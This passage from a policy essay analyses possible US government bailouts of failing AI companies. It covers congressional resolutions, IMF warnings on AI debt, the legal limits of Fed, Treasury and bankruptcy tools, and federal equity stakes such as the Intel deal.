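OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disowned the idea the next day. He wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). White House adviser David Sacks also promised there would be no federal bailout of AI.

Senator Elizabeth Warren thought these denials were too narrow. Her January 28 letter to Altman pointed out that he had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry (Warren, 2026). Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It had also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. OpenAI would gain from such help even if it received none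 of the money directly.

Healthy industries often get tax credits, and asking for one is not asking for a rescue. But Warren was right to distinguish aid to a company from aid to its industry, because the Fed is no longer allowed to rescue a single firm but can still support a whole market.

She also estimated that OpenAI's revenue could fall $300 billion short of its spending commitments, which totaled about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If the company took in $100 billion in 2028, as it forecast, and $200 billion in each of the next five years, it would have $1.1 trillion by the end of 2033. The estimate leaves out revenue before 2028, which would narrow the gap, and costs outside those commitments, which would widen it. It also relies on forecasts from 2025, so it doesn't reflect the current gap.

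On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats introduced a House resolution against AI bailouts. In the draft text, Casar (2026) opposes rescuing insolvent AI companies through section 13(3), the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), debt guarantees or share purchases, most of which were used in 2008. He wants failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, with priority for pension and retirement funds.

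The draft is stricter about banks than about AI companies. It rules out special help for "insolvent" AI companies, so a member could vote for it and still support a loan to one that was only illiquid. It also opposes rescuing financial firms "with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector", and doesn't clearly limit this to insolvent firms. Read literally, this could rule out an emergency lending program for sound banks, which Congress deliberately left possible in 2010.

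The resolution would not have the force of law. Casar wants an early vote in the new Congress to put every member on record, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution, as Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports. Some conservatives agree. The Townhall column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urged Republicans to adopt the principle, because investors who expect no rescue have more reason to examine what they buy.

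A promise like this may not survive a crisis. The Bush administration lent TARP money to car makers soon after calling them ineligible.

Other critics think the government is already helping in less visible ways. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. Their examples of covert bailouts are a permitting bill that the Senate has passed and the Securities and Exchange Commission's signal that it would exempt some data center debt from key requirements. The debt exemption is the better example because it could spread risky loans through the financial system. Faster permits would help healthy companies as much as failing ones, so "bailout" is too strong a word for them.

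### Debt and share prices in late 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) became more worried about AI debt over a year. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said investors had financed the boom mainly with equity, so a fall in AI shares would not necessarily spread to the financial system, according to *IMF*, on the Swedish news site Realtid. In April 2026 the IMF still thought an AI slowdown would have a modest effect on financial stability. By October 2026 it was warning that the consequences could be global.

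Borrowing had grown quickly in the meantime. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024.

The IMF also examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. In these deals, investors supplied AI companies with about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

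Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then orders $10 billion of chips. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and the order, and anyone who lent to the chip maker because of that order may lose money too.

The IMF's stress test still found that the world's banks would remain resilient overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up below their regulators' capital limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. A correction in AI could leave world output 0.4% lower and investment 1.3% lower by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The IMF cautioned that heavy borrowing might make the shock worse. An early sign of this came in July, when the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on AI shares it had bought with borrowed money and had to sell after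 its lenders demanded more collateral.

In November the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, had its worst week since 2020 and then rebounded, Townhall reports. Anthropic had just begun selling shares to the public. It had reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of the loss came from non-cash accounting charges, and its operating loss was $693 million. An AI company can therefore report a large net loss and still have little trouble paying its bills.

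### Would one laboratory's failure spread?

In late 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that a crisis at OpenAI could freeze the industry's "whole interlocking structure". Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, explained how this might happen. He said Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI stumbled, they would buy fewer, which would hurt economic growth and lower the value of chips that already secure billions of dollars of loans. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* also quotes Altman's answer that if OpenAI fails, "other companies will continue on doing good work and servicing customers".

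Altman has a good answer for most customers, who could switch to a rival's model, though some would need much longer than others. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products suggests that if an AI company failed suddenly, military users could go months without a replacement.

His answer does less for lenders. Suppose the owner of a data center owes its bank $1.5 billion a year and rents the building and its chips to a laboratory for $2 billion a year, and the laboratory fails. If rivals have taken the laboratory's customers, those rivals need more computing and might pay $1.6 billion a year, which still covers the loan payments. But if the laboratory failed because customers wanted less AI than everyone expected, its rivals have spare computing too. They might offer only $1 billion, and the owner would default.

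The danger therefore depends on why the laboratory failed. If it lost to competitors, the economy can probably absorb the failure. If demand for AI has fallen, lenders across the industry are in trouble, but rescuing one laboratory won't bring customers back. In both cases the argument for saving the laboratory is weak, and the argument for lending to sound banks hurt by its failure is much stronger. The hardest case is a collapse, whatever its cause, that makes every investor pull out of AI at once, because sound laboratories could then lose their funding too.

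### A laboratory that cannot pay on Monday

Suppose a leading laboratory owes $9 billion for computing on Monday. An investor has just backed out of a funding round, and it has $2 billion in cash. Its monthly finances look like this:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 billion |
| Computing to serve customers | $1.5 billion |
| Staff, security and offices | $0.5 billion |
| Training new models | $4 billion |

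It needs $7 billion by Monday and will go on losing $3 billion a month.

A failing AI company's suppliers might wait for payment. Bear Stearns had to satisfy many overnight lenders, but an AI company may owe most of its computing bill to a few cloud companies. Those companies would lose a major customer by cutting it off, and some may also own part of it, as Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. But a supplier with heavy debts of its own may be unable to wait. Warren notes that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it.

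If the suppliers refuse, officials could turn first to the Fed, as they did in 2008. But section 13(3) now bars the Fed from lending to the laboratory alone or setting up a wider program designed to save it, and AI laboratories are hardly part of the financial system.

The collateral would be poor too. The Fed waited for the prices of Maiden Lane's mortgages to recover, but that would not work with chips, which lose value as newer ones replace them. The model's weights may be worth a great deal to a company with the staff and computers to use them, but a Reserve Bank would find them very hard to value. A thief who copied them could also destroy much of that value overnight.

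The ESF is legally more promising for officials, mainly because its limits are so loose. A loan to the laboratory is an "instrument of credit", and the Treasury could reuse its 2008 argument about protecting the dollar. The argument would be even weaker than it was then, since one company's unpaid bill has a much weaker connection to exchange rates than a run on a $3 trillion industry. But the Treasury Secretary would need only the President's approval. A rival laboratory might have standing to sue, because a subsidized competitor could take its customers.

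The ESF also has enough money for a weekend, since its liquid assets of about $35 billion in September 2025 would cover the $7 billion. It could not support a large laboratory for long, however. OpenAI's commitments averaged about $175 billion a year, so those assets would have paid for about ten weeks of them.

The Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) comes closest to the power officials would want, but it covers only financial companies. Dodd-Frank generally requires a company to earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities, and an AI company earns its money from software. Officials would find that threshold much harder to stretch than TARP's definition of a "financial institution". The FDIC might be able to use the OLA on a large lender ruined by an AI company's failure.

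The Defense Production Act lets the government do more than put military orders first. The government can also make or guarantee loans to secure supplies needed for national defense, and the administration has used the act in deals with mining companies, according to WTOP News' *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026). An AI laboratory with military customers might qualify. But Congress has to provide the money, and the act restricts loan guarantees whose main purpose is to prevent a bankruptcy. To approve one, the President would have to certify that the company's failure would seriously harm defense production. He could hardly do so for a company that the Pentagon was trying to remove from its supply chain.

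That leaves bankruptcy, which is less destructive for an AI lab than it was for Lehman. An ordinary company can keep operating after it files, while a court order stops creditors from collecting old debts. Lehman's trading partners could still cancel their derivatives contracts because the law exempts those from the court's protection, but it generally doesn't exempt computing contracts.

In the example, filing would freeze the $9 billion. If the laboratory also stopped training new models, its monthly costs would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion. Its revenue would cover those costs even if it fell by a third. If revenue fell by half, the laboratory would be $0.5 billion short each month, and its $2 billion in cash would last four months.

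That calculation rests on optimistic assumptions about computing contracts. A bankrupt company must generally accept or reject a contract as a whole, so it would need its suppliers' agreement to buy less computing. Customers might also leave faster than expected, and a laboratory that stops training will soon have an outdated product. Even so, the company's managers and creditors would probably have weeks, rather than the weekend Lehman had, to find a buyer or a private loan.

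### Who would guard the model

Bankruptcy protects creditors, and a judge would have no particular duty to keep dangerous model weights secure. The existing managers would normally remain in charge, though the weights might be on the servers of a cloud company that the laboratory had not paid. Creditors would want to sell the weights for as much as possible.

The government could stop a foreign buyer more easily than a careless American one. It can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department could require a license before anyone sent the weights abroad. Export law would fit this situation far better than it fit the June order, because the weights would actually leave the country.

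The laboratory's largest rivals would be the most capable buyers, because they could run the model safely and pay quickly. But selling to one of them would further concentrate the industry, which Casar's resolution opposes. Antitrust law also makes large buyers wait, usually 30 days, or 15 in a bankruptcy sale, unless the agencies end the wait early.

Retaining safety and security staff is a more urgent problem. Much of their pay may be in shares that are now worthless, and competitors would quickly try to hire them. The laboratory could ask the judge to approve retention bonuses, although the law limits what senior insiders can receive. These bonuses would be easier to justify than AIG's because an unguarded copy of the weights could do lasting harm, but they might anger the public just as much.

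No federal agency could take temporary control of a failing AI laboratory, pay its staff and choose a careful buyer, as the FDIC does for a failed bank. The two House bills on AI emergencies concern stopping dangerous models and would not keep a bankrupt laboratory's security team at work. Officials would have to persuade the laboratory's managers, its suppliers and a judge to cooperate.

### Federal stakes since the Intel deal

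The government has also put money into technology companies by buying their shares. In August 2025 it acquired 433 million shares in the chip maker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of this was grant money that Congress had authorized in the CHIPS Act of 2022 and the government had already promised to Intel. A year later the shares were worth nearly $44 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (2026).

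Dozens of deals followed. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman 2026) counted 37 by the end of July, worth $27.6 billion. By November the government held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026).

Some politicians and executives want to extend this to AI laboratories. According to Townhall, Altman offered the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, and the administration considered it. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders to claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chip makers.

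Sanders expects his fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay every American $1,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If the payment is annual, it would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise that much.

The government took its stake in AIG for different reasons and on different terms:

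| | AIG, 2008 | Intel, 2025 | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 79.9% | 9.9% | 50% of each company covered |
| Purpose | Make shareholders pay for a rescue | Support American chip making and share in the gains | Share AI's profits with the public |
| Consent | The board agreed because the alternative was bankruptcy | The board agreed after President Trump had called for the chief executive to resign | Companies would have no choice |
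| Exit | The Treasury sold its last shares in 2012 | No announced plan | The fund would pay the public from its holdings |

AIG gave up its shares for a new loan, while Intel gave up shares largely for money it had already been promised. The government also dropped its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion from Intel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. Intel was formally free to refuse. But Trump had called for its chief executive to resign, and after the deal he withdrew that call and told reporters, "he ended up giving us $10 billion". The pressure on AIG came mostly from its own lack of cash, whereas much of the pressure on Intel came from the government.

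In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in Delaware, according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda*. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official, welcomes the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She thinks the administration has interpreted the law too loosely in order to justify taking ownership.

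The lawsuit that AIG's shareholders brought over the 2008 rescue helps Intel's shareholders argue that the government's stake is an illegal exaction, meaning that the government took money or property without legal authority. The trial judge in the AIG lawsuit found that the Fed's power to lend did not let it demand ownership of the company. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department's power to make grants might not let it demand shares in return. The government can answer that Intel's board signed a contract, but an agency needs legal authority for its contracts too.

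AIG's shareholders lost on appeal because the claim belonged to the company, which had chosen not to sue. Suing Intel's directors as well might help Paisner avoid that problem, because directors owe duties to the company.

Other agencies have firmer authority to hold equity. The Cable lists three that Congress has allowed to do so in some form, including the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. Asianet Newsable, citing Fortune, lists only the Development Finance Corporation as having clear authority. Neither list includes the Commerce Department, which holds the Intel stake.

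Oversight is also weaker than it was under TARP, which had its own inspector general. No agency keeps a full list of the current holdings. Klaassen criticizes the lack of an exit plan and sees the purchases as bids for control rather than rescues. Intel's shares have no equivalent of the rising dividend that encouraged banks to buy out the Treasury under TARP.

A government stake in an AI laboratory would add moral hazard. If the laboratory were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Officials deciding whether to cover its $7 billion bill would know that refusing could wipe out the government's holding, and lenders would know it too. The stake would also give officials a reason to hesitate before ordering an unsafe model off the market, because the order could lower the value of the government's shares.
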